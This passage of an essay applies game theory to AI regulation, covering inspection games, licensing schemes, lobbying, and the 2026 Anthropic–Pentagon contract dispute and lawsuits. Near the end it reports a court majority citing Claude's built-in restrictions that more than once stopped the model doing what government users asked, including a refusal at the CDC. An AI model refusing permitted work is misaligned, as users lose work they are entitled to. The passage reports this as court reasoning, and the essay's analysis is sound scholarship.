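The size of the fine still matters when it is small. If the fine were below 10, the lab would violate even if it were certain of an inspection. Tsebelis's result also depends on the regulator inspecting less when it finds fewer violations. An agency with a fixed inspection quota would not cut back, so a larger fine could deter the lab permanently.

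### Committing to inspect

A quota lets the regulator move first. Suppose the law requires it to inspect 21% of the time, on dates that the lab can't predict. A violation would then cost the lab 10.5 on average, more than the 10 it loses by complying, so the lab always complies. The regulator spends 0.42 on average, whereas it lost 3 in the game without a quota. The lab loses 10 with or without the quota. With the quota, a larger fine also becomes useful, because at 100 the regulator could get full compliance with about half as many inspections.

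In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) applied this model to AI firms and regulators in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to its strategy from that equilibrium.

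A lab would therefore like to lead as well. If it could commit to violating just under 10% of the time, the regulator would never find an inspection worthwhile. The lab would then lose about 9 on average instead of 10, and the regulator would still lose about 3.

Zhang and colleagues would let firms lead in ordinary commercial uses, where a bad shopping recommendation does little damage and firms need room to experiment. They want regulators to lead in military and safety-critical uses, and for any system above a set capability level, because firms tend to play down long-term risks. But one of their reasons for letting firms lead is that regulators struggle to foresee where AI is heading. That problem is probably worst for the most capable systems, where Zhang and colleagues want the regulator to commit first.

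The regulator's commitment to inspect also has to be credible. Once every lab complies, each inspection costs 2 and finds nothing, so an agency short of money will want to skip some. A statutory quota or a protected budget would make skipping inspections harder. Evaluators who work permanently inside the lab would too, since the regulator would already have paid for them.

### Who makes the regulator do its job?

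In the inspection game, the regulator cares about catching violations. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead models regulators that care only about their own income and costs. It uses *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of working out an equilibrium. Users, developers and regulators are separate populations in the model.

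In the main example, a user who adopts a safe system gets a payoff of 4. A developer gets 4 from each sale, loses 0.5 if it makes its system safe, and loses 1.5 if it sells an unsafe system while the regulator is enforcing the rules. The regulator gets 4 whenever a user adopts a system, for instance because the regulator's funding grows with the industry. It loses 0.5 when it enforces the rules and another 0.5 when it punishes a developer.

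The regulator receives a payoff of 4 whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by neglecting enforcement. Raising the fine can't help, because the fine doesn't affect the regulator's payoff. As neglect spreads among regulators, developers stop spending on safety. Users then all adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, or stop using AI altogether if it does them more harm than good.

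Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a government reward for catching unsafe developers. Suppose all users adopt AI and the reward is 2, which leaves the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishing. Regulators then do better by enforcing the rules if more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle in which unsafe developers attract enforcement, enforcement makes developers safe, regulators with nobody to catch stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The incentives are those of the inspection game, but behaviour keeps circling the equilibrium instead of settling there.

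The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses the payoff of 4 it would get from adoption. When users and developers behave well, the regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing the rules and nothing by neglecting them. Safe development is stable when the regulator gains more from adoption than enforcement costs (4 against 0.5) and the fine is larger than the cost of safety (1.5 against 0.5). Both conditions hold here, and raising the fine further would add nothing to stability.

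If enforcement costs 5, the first condition fails and regulators give up. Selective users then go without AI because no regulator has earned their approval, which leaves them worse off than trusting users if even unsafe AI would have been of some use to them. Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluators compete with labs for computing power and expert staff, so enforcement could easily be expensive for advanced AI.

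The remedy depends on customers refusing to buy, so it suits products that harm their own users. If an AI model helps a customer build a weapon, the victims may never have used the AI, and the customer has no reason to stop buying it. The game-theoretic model also omits the race between developers, which would make safety measures a greater disadvantage for any lab that adopted them alone.

### Can journalists do the inspecting?

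Users need some way to learn which regulators and developers are reliable. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a population of commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against adopting a system. A commentator can give up some payoff to investigate and get the answer right, or guess and be wrong half the time. Users who follow the advice reward a right answer with a better reputation, which adds *b* to the commentator's payoff, and a wrong answer subtracts 1.

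If all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than (*b* + 1)/2. When an investigation costs 0.5, *b* only has to be positive. When it costs 5, *b* has to be above 9, more than twice what a user gains from a safe system. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the cost of investigating largely determines whether developers behave safely.

The outcome also depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing, while a safe one makes 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Safe development is then stable without enforcement, and regulators stop enforcing because they no longer gain from it. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If the commentators investigate regulators instead, safe development again needs a large enough fine and cheap enough enforcement.

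Investigating developers therefore looks like the better use of journalists' time, but only if they can find the truth. They can't test a model that a lab has not released. They also rely on employees to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged employees from doing so. Even if journalists do expose a dangerous model, a lab that uses it only for its own research has no sales of that model to lose.

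### Language models in the same roles

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) assigned the roles of user, developer and regulator to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. When enforcement is cheap, the evolutionary model predicts that selective users will bring about trust, enforcement and safe development. In one-round games, GPT-4o mostly behaved as predicted. When Mistral Large played all three roles, users refused to adopt AI, developers chose unsafe development and regulators did nothing.

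Making users selective therefore helped with one language model and hurt with the other, although the payoffs were the same. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperating but gradually did so less, while cooperation between Mistral Large's players dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed a distrust of institutions from their training data, but did not test this.

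Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with commentators, again using GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them, and regulators neglected enforcement, as the theory predicts. The prompt listed all 16 possible outcomes with their payoffs and labelled the choices Option A and Option B. The results may therefore reflect how the two models read a long list of numbers more than how real regulators would behave.

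### How a weak rule can reduce safety

For many AI products, a lab builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A regulator may prefer to set rules for the specialist, because the risks of a medical product are easier to define than those of a general-purpose model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

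In the simplest version of their model, the lab first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each company stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

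Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The lab now knows that if it spends nothing on safety, the specialist will have to meet the requirement alone. The specialist would still make a small profit, so it would stay in the market and bring the product to exactly 0.4. The lab would get half of that, 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it got before. It therefore stops spending on safety, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

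| Minimum standard | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1, specialist only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the lab, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

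With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the lab carries on as before, because it would lose too much revenue by adding nothing. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer, but the lab adds just enough to keep the specialist in business. At a standard of 1, the specialist makes no profit, and any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market.

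If the regulator sets a standard for both companies, as in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. They could not have reached this result by agreement alone. Once the lab had brought the product to 0.5, the specialist would stop at 0.75, because it would then earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The lab would earn only 0.125, less than with no agreement at all, so it would not have made the effort in the first place. Regulation solves this problem by holding the specialist to the standard. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

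They prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. They also solve nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Backfiring appeared under all three bargaining rules they tried, when the standard was just below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway.

The model assumes that the specialist can do whatever safety work the lab leaves out. A medical company can filter bad advice, but it probably can't remove a dangerous ability that the lab built into the AI model. Even a strict rule would leave that danger in place if it applied only to specialists. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak standard could not make things worse.

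### Rules that only safe providers would accept

Inspections and fines work by catching companies that have broken a rule. A regulator can also use mechanism design to write terms of entry that attract only providers who know their models are safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible if the regulator sees only how a model performs on a limited set of tests.

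In one licensing scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence whose value depends on its model's test results. Suppose the fee is 15, and the licence is worth 250 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. If unsafe models pass 5% of the time, a provider that knows its model is unsafe can expect a licence to be worth 12.5 on average, which is less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. If safe models pass 60% of the time, a provider with a safe model can expect 150, so it applies.

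The scheme keeps out unsafe models as long as their chance of passing is no more than 15/250, or 6%. If they passed 10% of the time, a licence would be worth 25 to their providers, and the regulator would need a better test or a fee of at least 25. Singh and colleagues tried a version with the same fee and maximum licence value on two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. The regulator wanted to keep out classifiers that relied on the picture's background. The provider of the classifier that often did so could not earn back the fee, while the other classifier's licence reached the full value of 250.

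Regulators can't always design a scheme that keeps out every unacceptable provider and attracts every acceptable one. Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme is possible only if every random mixture of unacceptable models is also unacceptable and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. For example, suppose a rule requires at least 60% accuracy on both medical and legal questions. Model A gets 90% on medicine and 50% on law, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider who sends each question to A or B with equal probability averages 70% on both subjects and passes.

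On average, a licence for this mixture is worth halfway between its value with A and its value with B. If the licence is worth less than 15 with both A and B, it is also worth less than 15 with the mixture. The regulator therefore can't keep out A and B while attracting the mixture, even though the mixture meets the rule as written. Most checklists of separate requirements have this problem.

The regulator could reject such mixtures and accept losing some compliant providers. It could also replace the checklist with one average score. If it required an average of 75% across the two subjects, A, B and the mixture would all fail because each averages 70%. But a model that scored 100% on medicine and 50% on law would pass, so the regulator would no longer enforce a minimum for each subject.

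The scheme would be harder to use for the most advanced models, because their licences would be worth so much. If a licence were worth $10 billion and the fee were $10 million, unsafe models would have to pass less than 0.1% of the time. The provider also has to know whether its model is safe. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows what a convincing safety argument for a dangerous model would look like, a lab could apply in good faith with an unsafe model.

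### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Some of the most useful evidence about a lab never appears in tests of its products. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

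Readers may suspect the worst when a lab withholds evidence, as with the memo that OpenAI's board kept to itself, but they have less reason to if the lab may be protecting a real trade secret. Suppose half of all labs have alarming evidence and all of them redact it, while 40% of the labs with reassuring evidence also redact it to protect their methods. Out of 100 labs, 70 would redact, and 50 of those would have alarming evidence. A redaction would then raise the chance that a lab has alarming evidence from 50% to 71%, but not to 100%.

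Readers learned more from METR's report than they would have from a redaction alone, because METR could publish its conclusion. The conclusion was unflattering, and METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return has a reason to go easy on the lab, but METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, which suggests that this incentive did not silence METR.

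A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would not need the lab's permission to see it. If the regulator kept the evidence confidential, the lab could not withhold it on the grounds that rivals would see it. The public would still have to trust the regulator, so the regulator's incentive to do its job well would again matter.

### When labs help to write the rules

In all these models, the rules are set before the lab acts, but real labs also try to influence the rules. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose new research on how AI development and regulation shape each other. They expect that small changes in regulation could have large effects that depend on what came before.

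On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

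Judging by the inspection game, requiring the regulator to go to court could affect compliance more than the size of any fine. Suppose the requirement raised the regulator's cost of acting on a suspicion from 2 to 6, while catching a violation was still worth 20. The lab would then violate 30% of the time instead of 10%, and a larger fine would not bring the rate back down. Letting anyone act as an evaluator could also increase violations. If labs choose their own evaluators, strict ones may lose business to lenient ones, much as neglect spreads among regulators in the model by Alalawi and colleagues.

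A lab can gain from drafting a bill even if legislators want something stricter. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, current law is at 2, Congress's preferred law is at 8 and the lab's bill is at 4. If the lab's bill is the only one on offer, Congress passes it, because 4 is closer to 8 than 2 is. Suppose there is also a rival bill at 7, which may fail and leave the law at 2. If the rival bill's chance of passing is *p*, holding out for it leaves Congress an expected *p* + 6(1 − *p*) points from its preferred law, compared with 4 if it accepts the lab's bill. Congress should hold out only if *p* is above 40%. The lab therefore only has to push the stricter bill's chances below 40%. If lobbying cuts them from 50% to 35%, Congress will settle for the lab's bill.

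Labs can still influence regulation after a law has passed. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. For example, inspectors who hope for a job at a lab may be reluctant to embarrass it. If this reluctance cut the value they place on catching a violation from 20 to 10, the lab would break the rules 20% of the time instead of 10%. An agency that oversees AI labs is especially exposed to capture because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

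Anthropic's draft doesn't prove that the company wanted weak regulation. A lab that preferred a law at 7 but thought only a law at 4 could pass would also propose 4. A lab's response to a stricter bill with a real chance of passing would be better evidence of its motives.

In response to the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The episode resembles the model with commentators, except that the journalists exposed a proposed rule instead of an unsafe product. Until Politico published the draft, Anthropic could argue for it to members of Congress while most critics did not know what it contained.

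## What changes when the government is a customer that can punish?

A regulator can punish a lab for breaking a rule, but refusing a buyer's terms usually breaks no rule. An ordinary buyer can only take its money elsewhere, while a government also has legal powers it can use to punish a lab for refusing. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use two of these powers against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes.

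### How a threat changes a deal

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two bargainers will agree on. They choose the deal that maximizes (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*), where *x* and *y* are what the deal gives them and *a* and *b* are what they would get without one. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the sides never choose a deal when another would be better for both, sides in identical positions get the same, the units of the payoffs don't matter, and removing deals they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. When the two sides are dividing money, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

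Suppose a contract between a lab and a government is worth 100 in total to the two of them. Without it, the lab would make 20 from other customers and the government would get 40 from its next-best supplier. The contract therefore adds 40 to the 60 they would have anyway. If they split that 40 equally, the lab gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the government gets 40 + 20 = 60. Now suppose the government can also impose a loss of 60 on the lab if the talks fail.

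| If talks fail | Lab's outside option | Government's outside option | Lab gets from the deal | Government gets from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Punishment costs the government nothing | −40 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Punishment costs the government 20 | −40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Punishment costs the government 60 | −40 | −20 | 40 | 60 |

The government gains half the difference between the damage to the lab and its own cost, even though it never carries out the threat.

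Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested Nash's rule, the older method, against the outside-option principle. Under that principle, the two sides would split the 100 evenly because neither would do better by leaving, and a threat to make leaving worse would not change the split. Under both theories, a threat matters when the lab would rather leave than accept the terms on offer, which was Anthropic's position.

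The threat also has to be credible. In the third row, once the talks have failed, punishing the lab lowers the government's payoff by 20 and brings it no benefit. Nash's 1953 extension of the theory to threats assumed that both sides were bound to carry theirs out, but a real government needs another reason to do so.

### Two refused uses and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person directing it.

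That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The government answered that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as the acting attorney general later put it in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

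On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

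Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

An ordinary customer could have withheld the $200 million and its future orders. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the value of the contract.

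### Could Claude be both indispensable and dangerous?

Critics of the government say its threats to use the Defense Production Act and the supply-chain label contradicted each other, because the Act is meant for products the country can't do without and the label is meant for products it must keep out.

The two threats could still work together as bargaining moves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic would lose 10 by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refuses and the Pentagon can't replace Claude, the Pentagon will compel Anthropic to supply it. Anthropic then loses its restrictions anyway and also has a legal fight, for a total loss of 12. If Anthropic refuses and the Pentagon can replace Claude, the Pentagon will apply the label, and Anthropic loses 30. Refusing is worse than accepting in both cases, so the two threats together give a lab reason to accept whether or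 not it thinks it is irreplaceable.

This assumes that the Pentagon would carry out one of its threats, although it had options that would have harmed it less. It could have kept buying Claude on the old terms if it needed the model, or let the contract end if it didn't. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The two threats can also be reconciled, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more damage that supplier can do by withholding something. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes this case, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to find another supplier but a poor reason to forbid a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude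 in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did on its face.

The contradiction hurt the government more in court than it had in the talks. Lin counted the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. She also cited an email that Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 2 March, he had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

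### Playing suppliers off against each other

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A buyer that can point to rival suppliers may be able to get terms that every supplier dislikes.

Suppose a government asks two labs to drop their restrictions. If both refuse, the government has to accept them. If only one refuses, the government punishes that lab and buys from the other.

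| Choices | First lab's payoff | Second lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 6 | 6 |
| First refuses, second signs | −5 | 5 |
| First signs, second refuses | 5 | −5 |
| Both sign | 3 | 3 |

This is an assurance game, and each lab should refuse only if it is at least 89% sure that the other will refuse too. If the government could not punish, a lab that refused alone would get 0 instead of −5, and it would need to be only 75% sure.

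The government can do even better by *divide and conquer*, making different offers to the two labs. It promises the first lab a bonus of 2 if only that lab signs. Signing is now better for the first lab whatever the second does, since it gets 7 instead of 6 if the second refuses and 3 instead of −5 if the second signs. The second lab can foresee this, so it signs too. Each lab ends up with 3 instead of 6, and the government never pays the bonus.

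In their open letter that February, staff at Google and OpenAI accused officials of using this tactic. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. But the table doesn't explain this well, because a lab with those payoffs would refuse after seeing its rival refuse. OpenAI may have expected Google or xAI to sign if it did not, in which case refusing would have lost it the business without protecting anyone. It may also have been content with the terms, which included what OpenAI and the Pentagon described as a safety layer. If Hegseth was right that no other supplier had objected, the labs had no common position for the Pentagon to break up.

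Having several suppliers helped the Pentagon afterwards. By June, it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). In September, its chief technology officer confirmed that it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

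In the first Nash example, raising the government's outside option from 40 to 70 would cut the lab's share from 40 to 25, even if the government made no threat. A lab can raise its share by building something its rivals lack. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. At the time, the government was defending the label in court.

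### Punishing one lab to warn the others

A government that gains nothing from punishing one lab may still benefit if the punishment influences the next lab. In 1978, Reinhard Selten showed that this idea is harder to justify than it seems, using the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both.

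| In each town | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. The nineteenth rival knows that a price war can't affect the twentieth town, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, and every rival enters. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest, and Selten found the backward reasoning so unconvincing as a guide to behaviour that he called the result a paradox.

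In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson resolved the chain-store paradox by assuming that the chain's rivals see a small chance that it always fights. An ordinary chain then fights early on, because sharing the market once would prove that it doesn't always fight.

The same reasoning applies to a government that faces one lab after another. Suppose that, compared with signing, each lab gains 1 if it keeps its restrictions unpunished and loses 1 if the government punishes it. The last lab signs if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one half. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this threshold halves for each lab still to come, so a lab with four more after it signs if it sees more than about a 3% chance that the government always punishes. With ten labs left, including the one deciding, the threshold is about 0.1%. These thresholds hold only if the government gains more from each later signature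 than it loses by punishing one lab.

Only a few labs build the most advanced models, but each returns for new contracts, and thousands of other companies sell to the Pentagon. Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. According to notes published by Lawfare, the government's lawyer argued at a hearing that ending a contract is ordinary contracting even if it puts pressure on the company. The judge objected that the government was issuing "a warning to all of you". Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

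Other companies can only heed a warning if they know what provoked the punishment. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and would probably have made a quiet deal afterwards. A lab that believes this should stop objecting in the press but can still object in private. The appeals court that later upheld the other designation found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, so a lab that trusts this finding should agree to such terms.

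Schelling's work on threats also suggests that a threat works only if the target can escape punishment by complying. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic that option. But during the lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. Labs that expect punishment either way have no reason to sign, so the government's best argument in court weakened its threat as a bargaining tool.

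### What the courts did to the threat

A threat is weaker if a court may block the punishment. Suppose a lab would lose 80 from a ban on all dealings with the government and its contractors, and another 20 from exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems. If the lab thinks courts have a 60% chance of blocking the wide ban and a 30% chance of blocking the exclusion, it expects to lose 32 + 14 = 46 instead of 100. Under Nash's rule, the most the government could extract with the threat falls from 50 to 23.

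Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage, and the company had shown that it could not reach, change or switch off Claude once the military had installed it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but it had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

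Lin blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so it kept the same outside option as any other customer.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April, it declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, it upheld the designation 2–1.

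The majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of such models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had viewed one of these refusals differently. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

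The judges also disagreed about who should weigh the risks. The D.C. majority left that judgment to the president and the defense secretary. If courts usually take that view, labs should expect a threat to punish them on national security grounds to survive a lawsuit, even when the evidence for it is thin.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in the latest reports, from the second half of November, so going into December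 2026 the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in military systems. Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands.

In the invented example, this cuts the lab's loss from 100 to 20, but a court can't fully undo the damage from a real punishment. In the four weeks before Lin first intervened, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A cautious contractor may do so even where the law doesn't require it.

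### Why did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic may have refused because no realistic offer or threat would have made it allow the two uses. It may have wanted to build a reputation for keeping its word, which could help it with customers, staff and future negotiators. Or it may have expected Hegseth to back down.

A lab that refuses to drop its restrictions could be moderately committed to them and think the threat of punishment is a bluff, or it could be deeply committed and expect to be punished. An observer can't tell which from the refusal alone. Suppose refusing costs a lab a $200 million contract and, with probability *p*, another $3 billion in punishment. A lab willing to pay up to $1 billion to keep its restrictions refuses if it thinks *p* is below about 27%, while a lab willing to pay up to $3 billion refuses if it thinks *p* is below about 93%.

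The history of the talks suggests a real commitment more than a publicity campaign. Amodei defended the same two restrictions in private emails to the Pentagon from December, before the dispute became news, and offered to help the Pentagon leave. A lab that cared only about appearances could have looked for wording that sounded strict but allowed everything. But Amodei also published a long essay on these dangers in January and spoke to *The New York Times* in February, and Michael accused Anthropic in his memo of using the negotiations for public relations. Principle and reputation can also support each other, because a lab that gives in to one threat invites more. Selten's chain store has the same reason to fight new competitors.

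Anthropic's commitment may not have been absolute. Michael says its leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Amodei's argument about weapons also concerned what today's models can do reliably, so better models should eventually change Anthropic's answer. If Anthropic published what test results would satisfy it, outsiders could check whether reliability was the real reason. If the draft contract that Michael thought was "very close" on 4 March still barred both uses in substance, the Pentagon was the side about to give way.

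Anthropic knew what it was risking when it refused, because Hegseth had warned of the designation two days earlier. It could still have thought the risk was small, since Reuters called the designation unprecedented. But if Anthropic had simply misjudged the danger, it should have looked for a way to accept once it was punished. Anthropic kept negotiating for a few days, then sued, and was still fighting in October. This is evidence against a simple miscalculation, but it became weaker each month, because the Pentagon was replacing Claude and Anthropic had less and less to regain by giving in.

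The government may also have miscalculated. It threatened a company that valued the restrictions more than officials seem to have expected, and it used measures that a court then blocked.

The best evidence about Anthropic's reasons would be its own estimates, from 24 to 26 February, of how likely the punishment was and how damaging it would be. High estimates would suggest that Anthropic acted on principle or to protect its reputation, while low ones would suggest a misjudged bluff. Distinguishing principle from reputation would require knowing how Anthropic responds when a customer with no power to punish it secretly asks for the same two uses and offers a great deal of money.

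## Who counts as a player, and how are payoffs assigned?

Principle, reputation or a misjudged bluff could explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but each explanation treats the company as one player with one set of payoffs. An analyst chooses the players and payoffs before solving a game, and a different choice can reverse the result.

### When a lab acts as one player

A player in a model has to rank outcomes consistently, but a group can fail to do this even if each of its members does. Suppose a lab's founders, staff and investors rank three plans as follows.

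| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Pause | Slow pace | Race |
| Staff | Slow pace | Race | Pause |
| Investors | Race | Pause | Slow pace |

The investors here would rather stop spending than spend heavily and lose the race. Two of the three groups prefer a pause to a slow pace, two prefer a slow pace to racing, and two prefer racing to a pause. Whichever option the lab chooses, a majority prefers another, so no set of payoffs can describe what "the lab" wants. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

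Labs mostly avoid the cycle because they don't decide by majority vote. A lab acts as one player when one group can decide and no other group can make that group regret the decision. OpenAI's board could decide in November 2023, but the staff and Microsoft could make it regret the decision, so a model with "OpenAI" as a single player would leave out the dispute. Treating a lab as one player is also safe when its groups want the same thing, as they might if a rival copied its models.

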